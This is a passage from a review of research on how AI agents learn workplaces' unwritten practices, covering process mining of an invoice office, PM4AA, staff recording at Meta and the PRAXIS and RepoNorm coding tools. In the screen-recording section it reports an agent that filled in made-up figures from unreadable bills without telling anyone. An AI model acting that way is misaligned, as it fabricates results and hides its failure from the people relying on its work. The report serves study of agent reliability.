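*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, July 2025) describes a bigger trial in imaginary companies of 20 to 200 employees, with a language model playing each employee. In every company, one person knew everything about a data table. The researchers spread this knowledge through the staff in pieces, using a model of how diseases spread, so that most people knew a few facts or none. An agent had to write a full description of the table. It began with an employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, asked a question,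 updated its draft, scored the draft and listed its gaps. Then it either asked the same employee another question or moved on to someone else, often a colleague the last employee had recommended.

The agent achieved what Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall in 820 of 864 runs, or 94.9%. The term overstates what was measured, because a description passed if it mentioned every column of the table, and the agent knew the column names from the start. A language model compared the column descriptions with the originals and gave them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent gave its own work an average of 7.43 out of 10, which fell to 6.75 once it could see the original.

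In the simulated companies with 200 employees, the agent reached the one person who knew everything in only 14% of runs, but it still usually put together a usable description from what others told it. It would need that skill for the repair bills, which three clerks each understand in part. The simulation doesn't show whether an agent can learn what the senior clerk knows, because the researchers gave each simulated employee its facts in words, and the employee only had to repeat them. No simulated employee had a skill it couldn't describe or a reason to recite the official procedure instead. Zuin and colleagues have since started trying the agent on real employees at their own company, Kunumi, and report better documentation as a preliminary result.

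### Writing down where a rule fails

After people explain their work, someone has to write down what they said in a form that an agent can use. A list of rules tends to lose the most useful part, which is when the rules fail. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that organisations write down what to do but seldom record the cases in which doing it went wrong. They propose recording each rule with a situation in which it works and a real incident in which it failed, then looking for the one thing that changed between the two.

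The main example is a customer service rule that staff should show sympathy to an upset customer before discussing solutions. The rule worked with a customer who hadn't yet said what she wanted, but failed with one who kept asking how much money he would get back and grew angrier with every kind word. The two customers needed different kinds of response. The lesson "find out whether this customer wants to be heard or wants to know the amount" helps with many other customers, while "don't overdo the sympathy" would have helped with few.

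Li and Zhao call such a question a suspension when the agent has identified it as relevant but doesn't yet have the answer for the current case. If a database holds the answer, the agent looks it up. If only a person can judge it, the agent can ask that person the specific question. The instruction "Pass complex cases to a human" then becomes "pass the case on if you can't tell what the customer needs".

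The invoice office's rule is to pay on the thirtieth day, which works for the firm's steel merchant but not for the haulage company. The haulage company was short of money and the firm couldn't do without it, so either fact could explain why the clerks paid it early. Li and Zhao would have the agent compare cases that differ in only one of these ways. The agent therefore looks for a supplier that was short of money but easy to replace, perhaps the caterer for the summer party. If the clerks made the caterer wait the full thirty days, then need alone doesn't explain the early payments, and the agent should ask whether the firm could manage without the next struggling supplier.

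Nobody has yet tested whether rules written this way lead to better decisions. Li and Zhao offer a proposal and list experiments that could prove it wrong. They draw openly on Kelly's grids and Klein's interviews, and they accept that some expertise can't be written down in any form.

An agent can also estimate how much it may still be missing. Let p be the chance that the next case depends on some factor the agent hasn't yet recorded. If T cases in a row bring up no new factor, then with 95% confidence p is at most about 3/T. (The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/T), because the probability of T cases in a row with no new factor is (1 − p)^T.) After a month of 400 invoices with no new factor, the agent could put p below about 0.75%, which still allows for about three invoices a month that depend on a factor it hasn't recorded. The estimate assumes that the cases are independent, that the work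 stays the same, and that people report failures.

The last of these assumptions is the weakest. Like the technician who wrote no notes in his manual, people may keep failures to themselves if their names will appear in the record. New factors then stop appearing, and the record looks complete. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability". The agent can't tell whether there are no new factors left to report or people have stopped reporting them.

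### What people hold back from an agent

Companies have started to turn employees' know-how into skills for AI agents. A skill is a package of instructions, examples and sometimes scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how willing people are to contribute to one. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, and gave each a realistic problem from their field, such as a customer who wants a bigger discount than the salesperson may approve. The participants wrote what they would do and why, then discussed it with two colleagues played by a language model. The model turned their answers and the discussion into a draft skill, which the participants could correct.

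Then they decided whether their organisation could reuse it. Half were asked about sharing it with other professionals, and half about sharing it with AI systems. Thirty of 31 (97%) agreed to share with people, and 23 of 30 (77%) with AI. Those who agreed to share with AI were less willing to release their conversations (65%) than their finished work or written reasoning (87% each), though the group was so small that this difference could be chance. The group sharing with people showed a similar pattern. One participant called conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled", and others worried about private remarks on employees.

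Many people in both groups worried that their knowledge would lose its context. Those who shared with people mostly wanted to add more background, while several of those who shared with AI doubted that it could judge a delicate situation even with the background. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that their expertise gave them, and five of its 30 members brought up being replaced, compared with one of the 31 in the other group. Asked what would lead them to share more, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change, the AI group rated the promise of credit at 6.07 and the right to correct, restrict or withdraw their contribution at 6.03. Both ratings were about a point higher than in the group that shared with people. Some still preferred to stay anonymous, so an agent that writes up what the senior clerk told it should ask her if she wants to be named.

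Participants seldom changed the draft skills. The drafts may have been accurate, but people also easily accept a fluent summary of their own reasoning, for the reason Nisbett and Wilson gave. Song and colleagues did not test whether an agent with one of these skills could handle the next customer.

The study may also understate how much people hold back. The participants wrote their answers before they knew that anyone might reuse them, and decided afterwards what to release. In an office where everyone knows that the agent is collecting material for a skill, a clerk who fears for her job can describe the written procedure, agree to share all of that description, and leave out the pallet by the warehouse door.

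## An invoice office and a software project: recovering a process from its records

The agent can also study what the clerks have already done. Whenever a clerk registers an invoice or releases a payment, the accounting software stores the invoice number, the action, the time and usually the clerk's name. A list of such entries is an event log. Process mining means computing a model of a workflow from event logs, or comparing the logs with an existing model. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) includes an example from a purchasing log, in which one entry records that Sue approved order 2019-88201 at 9.55 on 25 July 2019. The basic methods need only the case (here, the order), the activity and the time, so they don't use the person's name.

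Suppose the agent takes the last hundred invoices above €5,000, all of which need a manager's signature under the written procedure. The software records when someone receives, matches, approves, holds or pays an invoice. The hundred invoices took four routes, which add up to 385 entries:

| Invoices | Route |
|---|---|
| 60 | receive, match, approve, pay |
| 25 | receive, match, pay |
| 10 | receive, approve, match, pay |
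| 5 | receive, match, hold, match, approve, pay |

Only the first route follows the official order, so 60 of the 100 invoices went through as the procedure requires.

### Counting which step follows which

A real log may contain thousands of routes, so process miners usually start by counting how often one activity comes directly after another in the same case. Match came directly after receive in the first, second and fourth routes, which makes 60 + 25 + 5 = 90 times. The other counts work in the same way:

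| First step | then match | then approve | then hold | then pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receive | 90 | 10 | – | – |
| match | – | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| approve | 10 | – | – | 65 |
| hold | 5 | – | – | – |

If the agent draws an arrow for each number, it has a directly-follows graph. In 2019 van der Aalst counted more than thirty commercial process-mining products, all of which started from this graph.

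The graph can mislead people, even though they find it easy to read. One arrow runs from receive to approve, because managers signed ten invoices before anyone had matched them, and another runs from approve to pay. An agent following the arrows could therefore receive an invoice, get it approved and pay it without checking that the goods had come, which no clerk ever did. The graph records only which step directly follows which, so it loses everything that happened earlier. It allows eleven routes of up to six steps, and the clerks used four. The number of longer routes is unlimited, because match and approve can alternate indefinitely. Van der Aalst's purchasing log produces a similar loop between the arrival of the goods and the arrival of the invoice, because the goods came first for one order and second for the other, although each arrival happened only once per order.

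Two measures describe how well a model suits a log. Fitness is the share of the recorded behaviour that the model allows. Precision is the share of the model's allowed behaviour that appears in the log. The official order allows one route, which the clerks used, so its precision is 100%, but its fitness is 60%. The graph has 100% fitness and poor precision. A model that allowed any step at any time would also have 100% fitness, but it would be useless. Process miners also ask whether a model would fit next month's cases and whether people can understand it.

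Instead of counting whole invoices, the agent can measure fitness by counting the steps that somebody would have to add or delete to bring each invoice into the official order. The 25 unapproved invoices each need one step added. The ten invoices approved too early each need two corrections, because the approval has to be deleted from the wrong place and added in the right one. The five held invoices each have two extra steps to delete. That makes 25 + 20 + 10 = 55 corrections. In the worst case, all 385 recorded steps would be wrong and all 400 required steps would be missing, for a total of 785 corrections, so fitness is 1 − 55/785, or 93%. A manager who hears that the office is 93% compliant will probably not guess that four in ten invoices departed from the procedure.

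### Two better models that disagree

Van der Aalst (2022), in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, treats the graph as a baseline and then describes stronger methods, including the inductive miner, which he developed with Sander Leemans and Dirk Fahland. Working from the top down, the algorithm looks for a way to divide the activities into groups that happen one after another, as alternatives, in parallel or in a loop. It then splits the log to match and repeats the search on each part.

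In the invoice log, every case begins with receive and ends with pay, so the algorithm first separates these from the activities between them. Among those activities, match occurs both before and after approve, and both before and after hold, so the algorithm puts match on one parallel branch and approve and hold on another. Some invoices have two matches, so it makes match repeatable. In 25 cases the second branch is empty, so it makes that branch optional. The other cases always include an approval, sometimes with a hold before it.

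The resulting model allows the steps taken on all hundred invoices, and an agent that follows it can't pay an invoice without matching it. It also can't pay a held invoice without an approval, which the graph would have allowed. The model isn't perfectly precise, since it would let a clerk hold an invoice before matching it for the first time, which nobody did.

Another approach lists rules instead of drawing a map. Declare, a language that van der Aalst developed with Maja Pesic and others, provides rule templates such as "B happens only if A has happened before". The mining software tries the templates on the activities in the log and keeps the rules that hold often enough. "Match before paying" holds for all hundred invoices and "approve before paying" for 75. If the agent keeps every rule that holds in at least half the cases, both become requirements.

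The inductive miner represented approval as optional and the rule miner represented it as compulsory, although both used the same hundred invoices. An agent that uses only one of these methods will probably not notice that it is unclear whether approval is required.

### Twenty-five payments without a signature

Nobody can settle that question from the log. The 25 payments may be an agreed exception, for example if the manager signed a yearly contract with the steel merchant in January and told the clerks not to bring her each delivery. They may also be a lapse, or she may have signed all 25 on paper and nobody entered the signatures. The ten approvals recorded before matching may be out of order because someone types in the signatures in batches, as the administrators at the northern print sites did with their dockets.

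The agent can narrow this down by sorting the 25 payments by supplier, clerk and date. If 23 of them went to the steel merchant, a standing contract is a good guess. If most fell in the two weeks when the manager was on holiday, a lapse is a good guess. Either way, the agent can then ask the head of finance a specific question. If the departure proves to be deliberate, it is a separate question whether the agent should copy it.

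*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about process mining in general. The same entry can be routine in one organisation and a violation in another, and a model of past work does not by itself justify an action. The paper calls for mining software to attach to each recommendation the evidence behind it, the authority needed to act on it and a record of how the software reached it. It also calls for benchmarks in which asking, waiting or refusing can be the right answer. The paper is a research agenda with no system to test yet, but an agent can already keep such a record for the 25 payments.

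An agent should leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. Antonov, Kourani and colleagues (2026) warn in *PMAx* that a language model may make up figures if asked to calculate them directly from a log. In their system, one agent receives only the column names, data types and a few sample values, and writes scripts that run standard mining algorithms on the user's own computer. A second agent interprets the results. They tested the system with five questions about a Dutch lender's loan applications, checked the scripts by hand and found them correct. Keeping the raw log away from the model protects confidential data, but in an office like this one the model can also miss clerks' comments. If a clerk typed "signed by phone" in a comment field, the model will receive the remark only if a script happens to put it in a table.

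### From eight years of records to five agents

In *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called PM4AA that generates running agents from a log. They applied it to Commitizen, an open-source tool that helps programmers describe their code changes in a standard form. Volunteers had worked on Commitizen in public since 2017, so GitHub, which hosts the project, had a long record of who did what.

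The first step is to download that record as an object-centric event log. An ordinary log assigns each event to one case, whereas an object-centric log can link it to several things. This would help the invoice office with the split bills for spare parts, which an ordinary log stores as separate cases. If both halves of a bill refer to the same purchase order, an object-centric log shows them together. Commitizen's log had 21,488 events from November 2017 to November 2025, involving 589 user accounts, 2,765 commits (saved changes to the code) and 1,459 issues (reports of faults or requests for changes).

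The second step is to work out what kind of task each commit belonged to. Programmers who follow the standard start their messages with a label, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a repair or "docs" for documentation, so a simple text search can sort them. The search found a usable label on only 1,721 commits, or 62%, although the project is devoted to standard messages.

Next, fixed rules give every user one of eight roles:

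| Role | Who gets it | Users | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | automated accounts | 6 | 3,394 |
| Issue reporter | people who discuss issues but never commit code | 425 | 16,037 |
| Maintainer | at least 20 commits, covering at least three kinds of task | 8 | 2,149 |
| Quality engineer | mostly quality work | 37 | 194 |
| Feature developer | mostly new features | 20 | 100 |
| Technical writer | mostly documentation | 23 | 71 |
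| DevOps engineer | mostly building and releasing the software | 4 | 15 |
| Contributor | everyone else who commits code | 66 | 236 |

Bala and colleagues chose the names of the roles and the limits in advance, so the pipeline could sort people into those roles but could not discover a role nobody had thought of. At the British printing company, it would have put Mary at the counter under customer service and missed that she also took jobs from the shop floor. Giving each person a single role also loses information. The eight maintainers also wrote documentation and tests, but the pipeline counted all of that as maintainers' work, which left the technical writers with 71 events in eight years.

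PM4AA then splits the log by role and mines each part in three ways. It draws a directly-follows graph, leaving out anything rarer than about 2% of the events. It runs the inductive miner to get a flowchart, and looks for Declare rules that hold in at least half the cases. A language model also writes a description of each role in plain English.

Six of the eight roles had almost nothing to mine, because their records contained only one type of activity and a single repeated step has no order to find. The exceptions were the issue reporters and the bots. A commit records that somebody changed the code, but not what they read first, whom they asked or which other solution they gave up. Oddly, the issue reporters' records include reviewing and merging changes, which projects usually reserve for maintainers. Some people probably appear in the log twice, once under the account they use to discuss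 issues and once under the name on their commits.

Finally, Bob, IBM's AI coding assistant, turned the models and descriptions into an application with five agents. It merged the feature developers, contributors, maintainers and DevOps engineers into one "implementation agent", because their work looked similar and the application needed to be practical. The agents' instructions include prohibitions. The issue reporter agent, for example, is sensibly told not to close an issue without strong evidence that someone has resolved it. But a log contains only what people did, so it can't show whether a step that nobody took was forbidden or just unnecessary. Such prohibitions therefore probably come more from the language models' general knowledge of software projects than from Commitizen's history.

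### What the tests of PM4AA found

Bala and colleagues tested the application on three issues. The first was a request for more content in the project's introductory document, which the application passed to the technical writer agent. The second was a request for a function that prints "hello world", which it passed to the implementation agent. The third was a report of a crash when someone uploaded large CSV files, which the bot agent labelled for review and assigned to a maintainer. The application handled all three correctly. Bala and colleagues call these sanity checks. They show that the parts work together, but not that the eight years of records made any difference, because a language model that had never seen Commitizen's log could have sorted these issues too.

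Ten master's students, teaching assistants and doctoral researchers then read the written instructions for four of the roles, without using the agents, and rated them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median rating was 4 for whether the agent's tasks were clear and 4 for whether it was clear what input the agent needed. It was 3 for whether a reader could trace the cause of a mistake. (They also gave a 4 to a statement about how little effort it would take to work with the agents. The paper describes this statement as negatively worded but prints it in a positive form, so the rating is hard to interpret.)

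The instructions received their lowest rating, a median of 2, for how clearly they said when an agent may act alone and when it must wait for a person. The technical writer agent's instructions received a median of 1.5 on this question because readers couldn't tell whether the agent would publish its changes or only draft them. Some readers also feared that the developer and quality agents would send work back and forth endlessly, or that people would spend their days checking the agents' output.

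Ten people from one university are a small sample, and none of them had to work with the agents. But the low rating has an obvious cause in the records. GitHub recorded that a technical writer committed a page, and the entry would be the same whether she first asked a maintainer in a chat or knew after five years that she didn't need to ask. Mining these records can give an agent a fair account of who does which tasks, but the agent needs another source to learn the limits of its authority.

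### What a threshold removes

In the invoice office, PM4AA's 2% cut-off removes a step that matters. Two per cent of 385 events is 7.7, and the clerks held only five invoices, so "hold" disappears from the graph together with the arrows to and from it. An agent with the simplified graph would know how to receive, match, approve and pay invoices, but not that clerks may set one aside, which a new clerk would learn in the first week. The only remaining sign of the missing step is that the graph shows 105 matches but the arrows leading to them add up to 100.

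The result depends partly on how the agent divides the log. If the agent gave the senior clerk a role of her own, with 130 of the events, the cut-off would fall to 2.6 and her five holds would be kept. If it grouped her with the other two clerks because all three mostly match and pay, the holds would be dropped. Mining the log for rules may also miss them. "After a hold, get an approval before paying" was true all five times, but only 5% of the cases support the rule unless the software also counts the 95 invoices that nobody held.

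Van der Aalst warned about such thresholds in 2019. In many logs, he wrote, fewer than 20% of the routes account for more than 80% of the cases, and the remaining cases probably cause most of the delays and compliance problems. Leaving them out can also distort what is still shown. In one of his examples, 500 cases go from a first step through a middle step to a last one in two days, and another 500 go straight from first to last in ten days. All 1,000 cases reach the last step, after six days on average. If a tool hides the middle step without recalculating, its graph suggests that only half the cases reach the last step and that they take ten days. When he tried two leading commercial tools on another log, simplifying as far as each would allow, they drew two different, incorrect versions of the process.

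Tools simplify graphs so that people can read them. An agent has no trouble with a long list, so it can keep every rare route and look at those first. Some will be mistakes, such as an accidental click on "hold", which the agent can find out by showing the five invoices to the clerks. It can't show them exceptions that are missing from the log. An exception that affects one invoice in a hundred has a 37% chance of not occurring in a hundred invoices (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), so the agent should read more than one month's records before it concludes that something never happens.

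### Recording the screen

Even a complete event log shows only that the senior clerk put an invoice on hold and when she did it. A recording of her screen would also show what she was looking at just before.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, which included checking attendance data and designing a company logo. Their software stored every key press and mouse action with a screenshot. An average session contained 5,831 actions. Merging related actions, such as successive key presses, reduced this to 981, which is still far too many to read as a description of the work.

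To get from these actions to a workflow, the software compares each screenshot with the next, pixel by pixel. A big change, for instance from a browser to a spreadsheet, suggests that a new step has begun. A language model then merges neighbouring steps that serve the same purpose. For example, widening a column, making a heading bold and adding borders might become "apply formatting to data sheet". The model also groups the steps into larger, named steps until one goal covers the whole task.

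In the people's workflows, a language model judged that the goal matched the recorded actions for 92.8% of steps and that 83.8% of steps were clearly distinct from their neighbours. The same model had written the goals, but its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human checkers.

Wang and colleagues also gave the 16 tasks to four AI agents and compared their workflows with people's. The agents' workflows shared 83% of their steps with people's, almost always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, while people used various ordinary applications. The agents needed 88% less time on tasks that both they and people completed, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower. The agents dated from 2025, and two of them ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so these success rates are out of date.

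One of the experiments bears directly on learning from practice. An agent had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read them, so it filled in plausible numbers without telling anyone. When the researchers gave it a workflow drawn from the recordings of people, it opened the bills one at a time, took down the figures from each, combined them at the end and completed the task correctly. On another task, the agent got lost among the folders, and a human workflow didn't help. Wang and colleagues suggest that it already knew what to do but couldn't do it. These are single examples, but they fit the expectation that a recording helps only when the agent lacks a method.

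The names the software gives the steps also need checking. When one agent made up data for five receipts, the software described the step as extracting data from them, because the user had asked for that. It could as easily mislabel the senior clerk's work. If she opens three old invoices from the firm that plates the door handles and then puts the new one on hold, the software might write "compare prices" when she was comparing dates.

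For the invoice office, a recording would add evidence that the accounts lack. It would show the old invoices she opened and the email in which a clerk asks a supplier to bill a spare part in two halves, but not the pallet of returned handles by the warehouse door. Wang and colleagues did not test this use of recordings, since their freelancers worked alone from full instructions and had no coworkers whose habits they needed to know.

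### Recording the staff

Employers have begun to collect such recordings on a much larger scale. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The company wanted to train agents in tasks that models still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in a memo that agents would one day "primarily do the work", and that people would instruct them and check the results.

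Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* and Computing's *‘Very dystopian’* quote staff reactions in their titles. Meta answered that it had monitored company computers in some form for years and would not use the data for performance reviews. But Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that promise alongside the company's plan to lay off 10% of its workforce. Employees handed out pamphlets, and some in Britain began to organise a union, according to News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026).

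At first Bosworth told staff that they could not opt out of the recording on their work laptops. After more than 1,500 had signed a petition, Meta let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported. Staff had worried that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. Then an engineer found that people across the company could open the recorded data, including private conversations. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported that Meta paused the programme in June. By then the objectors were demanding that it end "entirely, immediately, forever". Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended in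 September and that the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said that taking part would be voluntary if the programme returned, but has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

In China, companies ask for the knowledge more directly. Caixin Global's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026) describes employers who want staff to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows that the company can keep using after those employees leave. Xu Kejia, an intern at a large technology company, was supposed to write animation scripts but mostly taught an AI system to write them with a human touch. That often took her longer than writing them herself.

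Meta wanted models to learn general computer skills, which they can learn from recordings of anyone using menus. But recording everyone all day is a poor way to learn how one particular office works. The workers in Bernstein's factory hid their better methods when managers could see them, and clerks who know they are always being recorded can ask for a split invoice by phone. The recording would then contain a lot of typing but very little of the practice the agent needed to learn.

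The agent in the invoice office needs much less. It can already identify from the event log the kinds of invoice it can't explain. The senior clerk could have a recorder that keeps only the last ten minutes and saves them when she presses a button after holding an invoice. For the five holds in the log, this would produce fifty minutes of recording. She could watch each recording, add what she had seen away from the screen, and delete it if she wanted to. The head of finance would have to decide beforehand who else may look at the recordings.

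## A code repository with unwritten rules: learning conventions by trying the work

An agent can also learn how a workplace operates by doing some of its work and comparing the result with what the people there produced. Software suits this method well because a repository, which holds a project's code and history, contains thousands of finished pieces of work, and a computer can check a new piece in seconds. Jiang and colleagues built PRAXIS to teach coding agents a project's unwritten conventions this way.

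In *KOCO-BENCH*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a set of programming tasks to study why agents do badly in unfamiliar projects. They took 131 functions, pieces of code that each do one job, from 25 projects built on frameworks so new that models were unlikely to know them. In each task, the agent must write a missing function from a description, and it can read the rest of the project. It solves the task only if its function passes every test. To make sure that vague descriptions weren't the problem, the team had another agent try to write code from them and revised the wording until people judged it clear and complete.

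OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, solved 25 of the 131 tasks (19.1%) when it ran on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on, the result rose by 19.9% in relative terms, or about five tasks. Next they had the agent explore that code and summarise what it had learned about the project. Adding these summaries improved the result by only 4.8%, or one or two tasks. Most of the failures must have had a cause other than the agent not finding the right code.

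### Code that ran and failed every test

In one failed task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. The engine cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the user's question into an embedding, then looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

The agent's function ran without an error message but failed every test because it broke two conventions. This project puts each question into a fixed text template before embedding it. The passages need the same template, or the numbers that represent them can't be properly compared with those for the questions, but the agent embedded the bare passages. The project also has a shared router, a directory where other parts of the program look up how to call the language model. The new function should have registered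 its callback, the code that makes the call, in that router. Because it didn't, those other parts silently used a default model and produced wrong results.

No file stated either convention. Jiang and colleagues read through the agent's reasoning and found no sign that it looked for them or suspected it was missing anything. They conclude that an agent that lacks such knowledge has no reason to look for it. They describe only one case in detail and don't count how often this happened, but the case is convincing. The agent could see the relevant code, and everything it could check looked correct. The people who had judged the task description complete evidently didn't notice the omission either.

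People who build coding agents know this problem. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, which lists tacit knowledge that agents can't reach as one of six main challenges.

The code that handles questions applies the template, and other parts of the program use the router, so someone who suspected that there were unwritten rules could have worked out both by reading those files. Jiang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that such knowledge exists only in developers' minds. A developer on the project could probably have explained each rule in a sentence. Collins would call this relational knowledge, like the early payments to the haulage company. However, the agent had nobody to ask and hadn't identified anything to ask about.

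### Practising on work that is already done

PRAXIS makes the agent rewrite functions that already exist:

1. It picks functions that contain the project's own business rules, that many other functions call, or that call many others. It leaves out the functions on which the agent will later be tested.
2. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of inputs. PRAXIS keeps the function only if the inputs exercise more than 80% of its lines.
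3. PRAXIS deletes the code inside the function, and the agent writes it again.
4. PRAXIS runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version. If differences remain, it sees the original.
5. The agent turns its mistakes into "knowledge units". Each unit states a convention, when it applies, what evidence supports it and how reliable it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

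Suppose the agent practises on another function that embeds passages. Its version returns different numbers from the original on every input, so the agent has to find out why and discovers the template.

PRAXIS then attaches each unit to a dependency graph, a map of which functions call one another or use one another's data. If a language model judges that the unit also matters to neighbouring functions, PRAXIS passes it on to them, up to four links away. A lesson about the router can then reach a function that has to register with it, even if the agent learned the lesson elsewhere. Whenever the agent searches for, reads or edits a function, PRAXIS automatically adds that function's units to what the agent sees, because the agent wouldn't know to request them.

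PRAXIS shows the agent only units with a reliability of at least 0.7. If two practice sessions produce the same unit with reliabilities a and b, the merged unit gets 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two units at 0.6, both too low to be shown, become one at 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This is sound if the two are independent, but the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice. Later tasks provide a partial check. A unit at 0.75 rises to 0.8 if it contributes to a successful task. If the task fails, the unit drops to 0.6 and PRAXIS stops showing it.

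### How much the practice helped

With PRAXIS, OpenHands solved 42 tasks. The best competing system, OpenCollab, solved 36, so PRAXIS had a relative advantage of 16.7%. Jiang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of PRAXIS at a time:

| System | Tasks solved (of 131) |
|---|---|
| OpenHands alone | 25 |
| OpenCollab | 36 |
| PRAXIS | 42 |
| PRAXIS, learning from reading code instead of practice | 36 |
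| PRAXIS without the graph | 37 |
| PRAXIS, retrieving units by similarity instead of showing them unprompted | 37 |
| PRAXIS, with units as plain text | 38 |

The version that only read the code solved 36 tasks, 11 more than OpenHands alone, and practice raised the total to 42. Jiang and colleagues take the six-task difference as proof that an agent can't recover tacit knowledge by analysing the source code directly, but their results seem to support only a weaker claim. The agent's summaries had hardly helped in the preliminary test, so much of the benefit probably comes from showing the agent a specific lesson when it touches the relevant code.

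The benefit also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 went from 21 tasks to 56, while Qwen3.6-Plus went only from 34 to 36. Jiang and colleagues suggest that PRAXIS helps most when a model is generally strong but knows little about the field. Results also improved steadily as the number of practice functions rose from one to ten. In a separate test on six scientific projects, PRAXIS raised the share of bugs the agent fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%.

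Two volunteer engineers examined 75 of the knowledge units. About a third were business rules. Most of the others described how to call particular functions, what kind of data the functions expect, or what to do when something goes wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the engineers gave the units an average of 4.28 for truthfulness and 3.62 for how well the evidence could be traced. In the 50 tasks inspected, the agent had used the units in 41, and they had made a real contribution in 36. The paper doesn't say whether the engineers had worked on any of these projects, so they may have accepted plausible rules that the projects' developers would reject.

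### Rules that the tests don't cover

PRAXIS can find only conventions that change what a function does. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one that doesn't. An agent extended Jinja, a tool for generating web pages and other text, and its work passed all 171 checks. But it left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires. Comparing outputs would never reveal this omission, however often the agent rewrote the function.

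Their system, RepoNorm, instead reads the guides and the code, proposes rules and looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, for example, it found that several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, but that the function for adding up a list normally returns zero. It then narrowed the rule to functions that pick one element from the list, such as the first or the largest. The rule held for those functions.

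He and colleagues tried RepoNorm with three models on 121 tasks. With it, the agents obeyed 50 to 61% of the rules that the task didn't mention, up from 43 to 52% without it. Even with RepoNorm, the best model passed every test and obeyed every applicable rule in only ten tasks. RepoNorm and PRAXIS also both rely on existing code, which may itself be wrong. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that telling agents to follow a project's conventions makes them copy its security flaws more often.

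### Last year's invoices as an answer key

PRAXIS depends on an original function that it can treat as correct. In the invoice office, last year's decisions could serve the same purpose. The agent would take the invoices one at a time, look only at what the office knew when each arrived, and decide what to do before looking up what the clerks did.

The agent would always choose to pay the haulage company on the thirtieth day, whereas the clerks had paid within the week. It could attach a note to that supplier, which it would see whenever it opened one of the company's invoices. Comparing the accounts with the written procedure would also reveal this difference, but practice tests decisions the procedure doesn't cover as well. For example, the agent might charge a forklift repair to the warehouse and discover that the clerks had charged it to production.

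The clerks' decisions are a poorer answer key than a function, though. PRAXIS can run the original function on any number of new inputs, while each invoice has at most one recorded outcome, often without the reason for it. When the agent pays an invoice that the senior clerk held, it learns only that it disagreed with her, and it may wrongly conclude that she objected to the round sum. If the clerks split an invoice, the comparison would count the agent as wrong for correctly waiting for the manager's signature. Invoices that the senior clerk stopped by phone have no recorded outcome. The accounts also don't show whether a sharply worded payment query offended the supplier.

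If the agent is shown a few similar old invoices with each new one, as a simpler alternative to practice, the old decisions may sway it strongly. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on refund, warranty and insurance requests that were borderline under written policies, each shown with three nearly identical past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39.1 percentage points. More than half of that effect remained when the model was warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide.

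Yao and colleagues found no such pull towards the recorded decisions in the largest models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But when a search supplied similar cases with correct decisions, these two models agreed with a human panel less often than when they saw no cases, by 19.7 and 15.4 points. The facts of the old cases may have distorted the comparison. For example, a guest's complaint that the hot water ran out after ten minutes may have seemed minor next to a case where the guest had no water at all. The researchers wrote the near-identical cases themselves, and an office will seldom have three such close matches. Still, the results are a reason to turn old decisions into explicit rules that somebody can check.

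For new invoices, the clerks can supply the answer key by correcting the agent's drafts. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, suggest that if people repeatedly correct the same mismatch between invoices and orders, the correction should become a candidate rule. They would store each rule with its source, its purpose and when it applies, and have people decide whether to adopt it. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a similar system, in which an expert explains a correction in ordinary language and a language model drafts a narrow rule. The system then tests the rule on sample cases to see whether it would affect any the expert didn't mean, and a person must approve the rule before it is used. If the senior clerk corrected an invoice from the firm that plates the door handles, such a check could stop the agent from holding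 every invoice with a round sum.

### Learning from red crosses

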